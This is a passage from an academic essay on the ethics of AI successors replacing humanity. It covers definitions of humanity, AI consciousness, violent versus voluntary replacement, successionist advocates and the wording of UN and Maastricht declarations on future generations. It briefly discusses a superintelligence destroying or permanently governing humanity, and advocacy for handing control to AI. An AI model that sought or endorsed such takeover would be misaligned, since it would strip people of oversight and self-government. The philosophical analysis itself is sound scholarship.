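Whether replacement would end humanity depends partly on what "humanity" means. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Ord says his use of "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Others mean only *Homo sapiens*. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one would welcome a future without *Homo sapiens* and the other would consider that future the catastrophe to be prevented.

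Finneron-Burns explains why the narrow biological definition may also be unsatisfactory. She imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason, leaving *Homo sapiens* alive but without complex language, art or science. In another of her cases, people go on existing but every life is wretched. Many of us would say that humanity had ended in the first case, and some would say so in the second. This suggests that we care about what people can do and how well they live. Conscious AIs, or human minds copied onto computers, might do the same things and live just as well, in which case humanity could continue without any humans.

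Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, no matter what they can do. She explains why bodies matter using Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots compose music, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans.

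Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this unpersuasive. He thinks we need a sufficiently strong reason why kinship should matter to us before we base policies on it. This demand seems fair. People's feelings of kinship do show that they would lose something if AIs replaced humans, but a later generation might feel as much kinship with AIs as with other humans. Humanity would still have ended under the definition, but the definition wouldn't explain why those people should mind.

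Sauchelli approaches the question by asking what kind of thing each of us is. According to animalism, we are biological organisms, so no AI without a living body could be one of us. According to psychological theories, we are minds or selves, which persist as long as enough of our memories, intentions and character continue. On some of these theories, mental states need a biological brain. On others, which are based on functionalism, a mental state depends on the role it plays and not on what it is made of. Sauchelli says that superintelligent AIs could be some of us, perhaps "our exceptionally gifted brethren", if the functionalist theories are right.

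Sauchelli also tests these theories with a case in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything but their brains with artificial parts. Even an animalist who counts our evolutionary descendants among us would have to call this extinction. Sauchelli suspects that many people who study existential risk would disagree, and thinks they should adopt a psychological theory instead. A transhumanist who hopes to live on inside a computer can't consistently hold that humanity consists only of biological organisms.

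But we can owe something to a being that is not one of us. Sauchelli points out that animals deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, and that AIs might too. If Ada built Dot with a life at −5, she would wrong Dot whether or not Dot was human. In this sense, AI successors could be future generations that we have duties to, even if they were a new kind of being.

A separate question is whether creating AI successors would fulfil a duty to ensure that there are future generations. A town that has promised its founders to keep their language alive doesn't keep that promise by taking in newcomers who never learn it, even though the newcomers have the same right to clean water as everyone else. Whether AI successors would be enough depends on why there ought to be successors. If the reason is that good lives matter, Dot's life would be enough. If the reason is to finish the scientific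 work that people have begun, Knutzen could let AIs continue it. Jonas wanted there always to be beings who can take responsibility, and AIs might be such beings, although his imperative refers to humanity.

Frick's view has less clear implications for AI successors. AIs might have most of the capacities that he thinks give humanity its value, such as language, reason and art. But he asks us to preserve what already exists, and Cohen's conservative attitude would likewise give people some reason to keep humanity even if its replacement would be better.

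### Why consciousness matters

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose AI successors as a fallback and don't welcome extinction. They imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or an incurable virus, that leaves people time to prepare. Humanoid robots could learn particular people's memories, voices and characters, much as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl to take her place if she dies. They accept that such robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are, but think the robots would still preserve part of humanity's value. The robots might behave morally, even sacrificing themselves for others, and might be able to restart life from its chemical components if all life had died out.

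Restarting life would be valuable if conscious beings eventually evolved, but the robots' value would then come from what they made possible. Their moral behaviour is a weaker reason to value them, because if no robot can feel anything, it is hard to see what one robot gains from another's sacrifice.

Erler makes a similar criticism in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. He grants that some goods, such as knowledge and achievement, might not depend on experience. We might even survive as unconscious machines, if personal identity consists in psychological continuity and mental states don't require consciousness. But he asks how many of us would choose extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make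 endless advances in science and culture while no conscious being notices. Erler doubts that such a world would have much value, and thinks we would have far stronger reasons to create successors if they were conscious.

This determines the entry in the last column of Ada's table. If Dot has no experiences, and welfare requires experience, then there is nobody to have a welfare level. The entry should be Ω, and Successors differs from No Children only in that a machine is running. If Ada is unsure, she can multiply Dot's 9 by the probability p that it is conscious. The expected total for Successors is then 7 + 9p, which exceeds Conserve's 13 only if p is greater than two-thirds. This calculation favors replacement, because it leaves out the possibility that Dot is conscious and suffers.

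It may be very hard to find out whether AI successors feel anything. Shiller concedes that it is reasonable to think we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test, devised by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, in which examiners ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts and see how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. They think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training restricted them. Since these models learn from what people have written about such ideas, passing would show little about whether they feel anything. A mistake about Dot affects one life, but a mistake about humanity's successors could leave a world with nobody in it to notice the mistake.

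Consciousness may not be the only condition. *Should The Future Be Human?* adds that AIs would be more acceptable as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity. Distinctness also matters if we add up welfare, because a thousand identical copies of Dot could either raise the total for Successors from 16 to 9,007 or count as one life running in a thousand places.

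### Violent, coerced and voluntary replacement

The next table assumes that the AIs are conscious and live better lives than later humans would have. In violent replacement, someone kills the remaining humans. In coerced replacement, nobody dies early, but people lose, against their will, the ability to have children. In voluntary replacement, everyone freely stops having children and helps to create the AIs.

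| Position | Violent | Coerced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties hold only if there will be future people | Wrongs the victims, on other grounds | Wrongs those coerced, on other grounds | Permissible so far as these duties go |
| Extinction wrongs only those who live through it | Wrongs the victims | Wrongs those coerced | Wrongs nobody |
| People who are never born have claims | Wrongs the victims | Wrongs those coerced | Favoured if possible AIs have claims too, otherwise perhaps wrong |
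| The duty is owed to the dead | Wrongs the victims and perhaps the dead | Wrongs those coerced and perhaps the dead | Perhaps wrongs those who made sacrifices for a human future |
| The duty is owed to the living | Wrongs the victims | Wrongs those coerced | Wrongs nobody, since all consent |
| Losing future lives is bad, though bad for no one | Wrong if people have rights against it, otherwise the gains could justify it | Same as for violent replacement | Favoured, since the AIs live better lives |
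| Humanity has final value | Wrongs the victims and destroys something valuable | Wrongs those coerced and destroys something valuable | Some reason against it, unless the AIs continue what is valuable |

Almost every position condemns the first two kinds of replacement, mostly because of familiar objections to killing and coercion. The exception is a theory that adds up welfare and recognises no rights. Under such a theory, if there were enough successors with good enough lives, their welfare could outweigh the deaths of eight billion people. Many philosophers would take this implication as a good reason to recognise rights.

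The table's assumption is also much less plausible for violent replacement. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might still be a "super-successor", because it would incorporate much of what people had been and done. Erler replies that the usual scenarios involve an unconscious system, built as a tool, that pursues a badly specified goal. We have little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

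Real cases might not fit any one column. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Eigenism* that replacement could happen if people did nothing while economic forces gradually eroded their influence. Suppose human workers can no longer compete with AIs, and families become too poor to have the children they want. Nobody has sterilised them, but they have hardly made a free choice to have fewer children. Finneron-Burns's argument about voluntary extinction does not excuse a society that allows this, because people could object to losing the opportunity to raise a family.

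### Advocates of succession

The argument Shiller presented as speculative in 2017 now has a following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether we should pass the flame to AI if AI could spread it further. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter, Sigal Samuel, that human extinction would be acceptable because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

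Faggella's argument depends on whether AI would carry the flame, but the researcher's argument doesn't mention this. A library also preserves human writing, and nobody thinks its books could take our place. Samuel's own objection is that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This counts against the idea that we should step aside for the good of the cosmos. But if AIs were conscious, they could be valuable to themselves too.

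It is unclear how many people want AI to replace humans. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people hold such views but that they hold very influential positions, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humans to the small program that starts up a computer. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace our species.

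Torres (2026) also thinks, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by independent AIs but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They want to become these posthumans themselves, for instance by merging with machines or uploading their minds. On a psychological theory of what we are, those people might survive the change. Anyone who could not or would not transform, and who had no human descendants, would be in much the same position as if independent AIs had taken over.

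Other people want to hand over control without ending humanity. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or his company supports this, though Williams doubts the denial. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who did not want humanity to lose control permanently but could see no other option once superintelligence exists. Under a handover, people could keep having children for thousands of years. Those children would certainly be future generations, and they could complain that we gave away their chance to govern themselves before they were born.

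*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideas like these spread because people who see AI advancing and fear the consequences can feel better by deciding that replacement would be good or heroic, or at least inevitable. This might explain the ideas' popularity, but it doesn't show that they are false. Shiller offers a similar explanation of his opponents' views when he compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Both sides have motives for believing what they do, so we still have to assess their arguments.

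### Preferring our own kind

Panickssery (2025), in *why i am not a successionist*, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as people prefer their own families. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed what came next, as in our evolution from apes. She contrasts this with a case in which the apes raised llamas for meat, and the llamas grew clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over.

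The comparison with families is strongest when replacement would harm people who already exist. Someone who refuses to let a stranger take her sister's place is loyal to her sister, but Bea doesn't exist yet, so Ada can't be loyal to her in the same way. Panickssery could answer that people commonly want descendants of their own before they have a particular child in mind. That is a good reason for them to have human children. It is less clear that it gives anyone a duty to keep humanity going, because a generation without that preference wouldn't have this reason.

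One commenter objects that we also have an inborn urge to hurt our rivals, and that we try to overcome it. Another replies that we can keep a preference for our own kind without giving up our other goals, whereas an urge to hurt people interferes with those goals. This reply holds as long as there is room for both humans and AIs. If resources were scarce, as Shiller assumes, people would have to decide how much welfare to give up to favor their own kind.

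Hendrycks tries to build this kind of partiality into a formula. He proposes that an agent u should value an outcome by adding up the wellbeing w of every being i, after multiplying it by that being's connectedness c to the agent:

S_u = Σ c_u(i) · w(i)

Connectedness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the agent's memories, values, relationships and projects another being carries. An egoist assigns 0 to everyone else, and a utilitarian assigns 1 to everyone. Beings that carry the same piece of information share the credit for it, so creating trillions of nearly identical AIs adds very little. Hendrycks uses this to resist an AI version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a hundred trillion barely contented AIs replace a billion people with deeply fulfilling lives.

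To apply the formula to Ada, suppose that Bea or Dot would live only after her death, so that Ada shares no credit with either. If her connectedness is 1 to herself, 0.5 to Bea and 0.1 to Dot, Conserve is worth 5 + (0.5 × 8) = 9 and Successors is worth 7 + (0.1 × 9) = 7.9, so Ada should conserve. But the result changes if her connectedness to Dot is above two-ninths, or about 0.22. Her connectedness to an AI that had shared her projects and private conversations for decades might well be higher than that.

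Hendrycks wants people and AIs to build up this kind of shared history because he expects it to give AIs a reason to protect us. By his own formula, that history would also make AIs more acceptable as our replacements. The formula therefore counts against AI successors more for being strangers to us than for being AIs. It also gives little weight to distant human generations. Hendrycks notes that connectedness tends to fade over time, so our descendants in the far future might be nearly as unconnected to us as an unfamiliar AI.

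### Counting only people who exist now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further and asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if we consider only people alive today. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die anyway unless something changes. If people have forty years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or let them live for 1,400 years, then a 5% chance of success gives them 70 expected years, more than the forty they have now. Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that an immediate launch is optimal in some of Bostrom's models even if the chance of doom is 95%.

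This is Parfit's thousand-year case with a large risk added, and the calculation leaves out everyone who might come later, whether human or artificial. Häggström finds this restriction uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to examine the question from an impersonal perspective but set this aside, and that a full answer would have to consider other important factors.

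Even if only existing people count, the calculation leaves out consent. A contractualist would ask what objections someone could raise if they preferred forty fairly safe years to a small chance of 1,400. Patients can refuse risky surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence on these terms would impose the risk on billions of people who had never agreed to it.

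## What declarations on future generations can forbid as worded

Someone who wants a rule against replacing humanity with AI might look for one in the declarations that governments, UN agencies and human rights experts have issued on behalf of future generations. These documents contain three kinds of clause:

- A safeguarding clause tells people now alive to protect the needs, interests or rights of future people.
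- A defining clause sets out who counts as a future generation.
- A continuation clause tells people now alive to see to it that humankind continues.

Only a continuation clause, which requires that there be future humans, can forbid a future without them. People can break it by having no successors. A safeguarding clause requires only that any future people be protected, so nobody can break it if there are none, just as nobody without a dog can break Narveson's rule that dog owners must keep their dogs on leads.

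Suppose a safeguarding clause requires Ada to give anyone who lives after her a life of at least 5. Deplete breaches it, because Cora has only 4, but both Conserve and No Children comply. A continuation clause that applied to Ada alone would instead forbid No Children and allow Deplete.

A defining clause determines whom a safeguarding clause protects, though it forbids nothing by itself. If "future generations" meant everyone who could exist, Bea would be included even under No Children, and Ada might breach the safeguarding clause by not having her. But then Ada would breach it whatever she did, since Bea and Cora can't both exist. Limiting the definition to people who will exist avoids this problem, but then the safeguarding clause can't forbid No Children.

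### Needs, interests and rights

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations in 1997. Article 1 makes present generations responsible for ensuring that "the needs and interests of present and future generations are fully safeguarded". In *Duties to the future through an intergenerational equity lens* (2024), the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination treats this as the most recognisable statement of intergenerational responsibility.

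Article 1 also covers people alive now, so it condemns most ways of going extinct. Neither a nuclear war nor forced sterilisation would safeguard the interests of present generations. If Scheffler is right that many of our projects depend on successors, even a painless extinction imposed on us could breach it. But in a voluntary replacement, the living freely give up those interests, and there are no later people whose interests they neglect. If people breached Article 1 whenever they acted against their own interests, it would also forbid much risky mountaineering. The view that we have duties to future people only if there will be any is enough to justify what the article requires for later generations.

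The phrase "needs and interests of future generations" appears ten times in the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), but no clause requires anyone to ensure that such generations exist. A few passages come close. One principle calls for an environment "where humanity lives in harmony with nature", which would be impossible without humanity. But the principle is about climate change and environmental protection, so it more naturally describes how people should live while they are here. Governments also pledge to cooperate in responding to "declining birth rates", but the same sentence mentions rapid population growth and doesn't commit them to raising or lowering the number of births. They promise to preserve languages and traditions, which AI successors might be able to do. They also promise to reduce the risks of new technologies through inclusive governance, but a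 replacement that everyone had agreed to might satisfy even that. Like Article 1, the declaration needs only conditional duties to justify its concern for later people, and it doesn't condemn voluntary replacement.

The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), drafted by Liebenberg, Khalfan, Sepúlveda Carmona and other human rights experts, use stronger language. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles*, their most important contribution is to treat future generations as holders of human rights, whereas recent UN documents mention only the interests of future generations. This matters a great deal for people who will live with polluted water or a ruined climate, but it makes no difference in the case of a future without people, because a right needs a holder just as an interest does.

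Under the Maastricht Principles, states also violate their obligations if they build or use AI systems that put later generations' "full enjoyment of human rights" at risk. Since these rights include self-determination, this clause could well forbid a handover in which people go on having children but an AI governs them forever. It would also protect anyone born during a replacement that took several generations. But if everyone now alive freely stopped having children and built AI successors, there would be no later humans whose rights the AIs could threaten. As worded, the clause is therefore stricter about AIs that rule future humans than about AIs that replace humans altogether. Feinberg's position would justify this difference, because he thinks future people have rights only if they come into existence.

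Some safeguarding clauses protect the planet for the people who will inherit it. The United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), a report by the Secretary-General, describes a principle that each generation should leave its successors "a planet in at least as good a condition" as it received. This means conserving the diversity of resources, the quality of the environment and fair access to both. A dwindling population might conserve diversity and quality very well, and after it died out there would be nobody to be denied fair access. The Maastricht Principles likewise call for special caution when conduct threatens irreparable harm to "the Earth's ability to sustain human life". An Earth that could still support billions of people has kept that ability even if nobody lives there.

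### Who future generations are

The United Nations declaration defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". The Maastricht Principles define them as generations that don't exist yet but "will exist and who will inherit the Earth". The phrase "will inherit" need not commit present people to having heirs, though one could read it that way. If a woman leaves her house to whatever grandchildren she will have, she has said who should get the house, but she has not obliged her children to have children.

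Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, cite a projection that more than ten billion people will be born before the end of this century. If people stopped having children, the projection would be false, and the people never born would not have been among those who "will exist". Basson and colleagues also argue that we can have duties to people we can't yet identify, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. Feinberg made a similar point, but the argument doesn't establish a duty to those residents if Mumbai has none by then. Basson and colleagues accept this limit, saying that the rights belong to people who will exist, "not those that necessarily ought to exist".

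The Maastricht Principles add that they recognise neither a right of human embryos or fetuses to be born nor "an obligation on any individual to give birth to another". The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination uses nearly the same words. OpenGlobalRights explains that without this clause, people might use the rights of future generations to undermine women's reproductive freedom.

The clause denies a right to be born only to embryos and fetuses. If Ada never conceives Bea, Bea is neither, so the clause does not strictly deny her that right. The commentary fills this gap by stating that international law gives no future person such a right. It argues in part that individuals have no obligation to have children, and that potential people therefore have no right to be born. This follows only if only individuals could owe them such a duty. Someone who thinks possible people have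 claims could say that a whole generation owes it to them to have enough children, even though no particular person does.

The clause also allows for a collective duty that is not owed to possible people. A society might have a duty to keep humanity going and try to fulfil it by making parenthood easier, without obliging anyone to give birth. The Maastricht Principles don't contain such a duty. The clause itself doesn't condemn voluntary replacement and, if anything, protects each person's decision not to have children. Anyone who gives great weight to people's control over their own bodies could justify the clause, even if they think extinction would be bad.

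According to the commentary, national, ethnic, religious and racial groups have a collective right that nobody intentionally try to destroy them by preventing births among them. These groups already exist, so the right fits the view that we owe duties to the living. If someone sterilised all of humanity to make way for AIs, every such group could complain. The case differs if a group's members all freely decide to have no children, because nobody is doing this to them.

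Taken literally, the UN definition might even include AI successors. They don't exist yet, they would inherit this planet, and the definition doesn't contain the word "human". If so, the declaration would call for safeguarding the needs and interests of our replacements. But the people who use these definitions clearly have humans in mind. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination expects future generations to include "people of all ages from children and youth to older persons". Basson and colleagues describe them as the descendants of people now alive, and the Secretary-General says that some basic rights will always matter to people "as biological beings". On this narrower reading, AI successors are not future generations, but if they replaced humanity, there would still be no future generation whose rights anyone had violated.

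### Keeping humankind going

Article 3 of the UNESCO declaration, which Basson and colleagues quote in full, is a continuation clause. Under its first sentence, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". People could breach this without making anybody's life worse. The people in Parfit's thousand-year case, for example, would maintain humankind for a thousand years but do nothing to perpetuate it. Their unanimous consent wouldn't excuse the breach, because the article makes no exception for consent.

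The article only requires people to strive, so a generation that did its best to deflect an asteroid and failed would not have breached it. They must also act with due respect for human dignity, which presumably rules out forcing anyone to have a child. The duty falls on generations, so Ada can choose No Children as long as enough other people are having children. The article also sets no minimum population. If AIs took over most of the Earth and left a few human communities to carry on, as Shiller suggests, humankind would still continue.

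Conditional duties can't justify Article 3, but Jonas's duty to ensure that human beings exist could, and so could Frick's view that humanity has final value. The argument from additional lives supports Article 3 only if AIs would not live better lives than humans. A duty owed to people alive now would justify only a weaker article that would lapse if everybody agreed to end humanity.

Whether Article 3 condemns voluntary replacement depends on whether AIs can count as humankind. Its second sentence suggests they can't. It begins with "Consequently" and adds that "the nature and form of human life must not be undermined". If this follows from a duty to perpetuate humankind, then "humankind" seems to mean beings with roughly our nature and form, and a digital mind with no body fits that description poorly. On this reading, Article 3 condemns voluntary replacement and may also condemn a future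 in which people gradually turn themselves into machines, even if each of them survives the change.

Other documents use similar language without imposing this duty. The Maastricht Principles describe human generations as "an unbroken continuum", but this phrase only describes how generations have followed one another so far and doesn't require them to continue. The Secretary-General's report describes humanity as a community that spans generations and has "the common goal of survival of humankind". A common goal isn't yet a duty, since people who share a goal can usually agree to give it up.

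The same report mentions an argument that present people can't have duties to future people, because every duty requires a corresponding right and people who don't exist can't have rights. One reply it describes is that a duty can exist even if nobody holds a corresponding right. The report concludes from this that future generations can have rights, which doesn't follow. If the reply is correct, it shows only that a duty doesn't need a rights-holder. Article 3 depends on a duty without a rights-holder.

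### Two sample clauses

To see how much depends on the wording, compare two clauses that a drafter might propose. The first is owed to future people:

"We owe it to everyone who will be born after us to leave them the means to live well and to govern themselves."

The second is not owed to anyone:

"People alive at any time must together do what they reasonably can to ensure that human beings continue to exist. They owe this duty to no one, and no one can release them from it. No individual is obliged to have a child. Artificial beings do not count as human beings."

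The table shows which futures each clause forbids, assuming that violent replacement kills everyone at once and that nobody is born after the decision in the other cases without later humans.

| Future | Owed to future people | Owed to no one |
|---|---|---|
| People use up resources and leave later humans in poverty | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Everyone freely stops having children | Allowed | Forbidden |
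| Violent replacement by AIs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Coerced replacement by AIs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Voluntary replacement by AIs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| AIs govern humans forever, and humans keep having children | Forbidden | Allowed |

The first clause doesn't even forbid violent replacement, because all the victims are already alive. Other rules forbid killing them, but a declaration that mentioned only future people would not. UNESCO's Article 1 avoids this gap by also covering present generations.

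A declaration could contain both clauses, which together would forbid every future in the table. They might conflict on Handfield's dying planet, where any children would have wretched lives. Having children there would breach the first clause, but having none would seem to breach the second. The words "what they reasonably can" might resolve the conflict, if it isn't reasonable to continue humanity by creating people who will suffer.

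The second clause is harder to defend because its supporters can't point to anyone a breach would wrong. Its last sentence also needs a separate defence. Frick's view might support that sentence, but someone who cares only about how good future lives are would want to delete it. Without it, the clause might allow voluntary replacement.

A drafter might try to combine the two ideas by writing "We owe it to future generations to ensure that they exist." This is close to what people often say about extinction, but it is a strange duty. The people to whom we owe it will exist only if we fulfil it, and then they have nothing to complain about. Unless people who are never born can have claims, breaking this duty could never wrong anyone.
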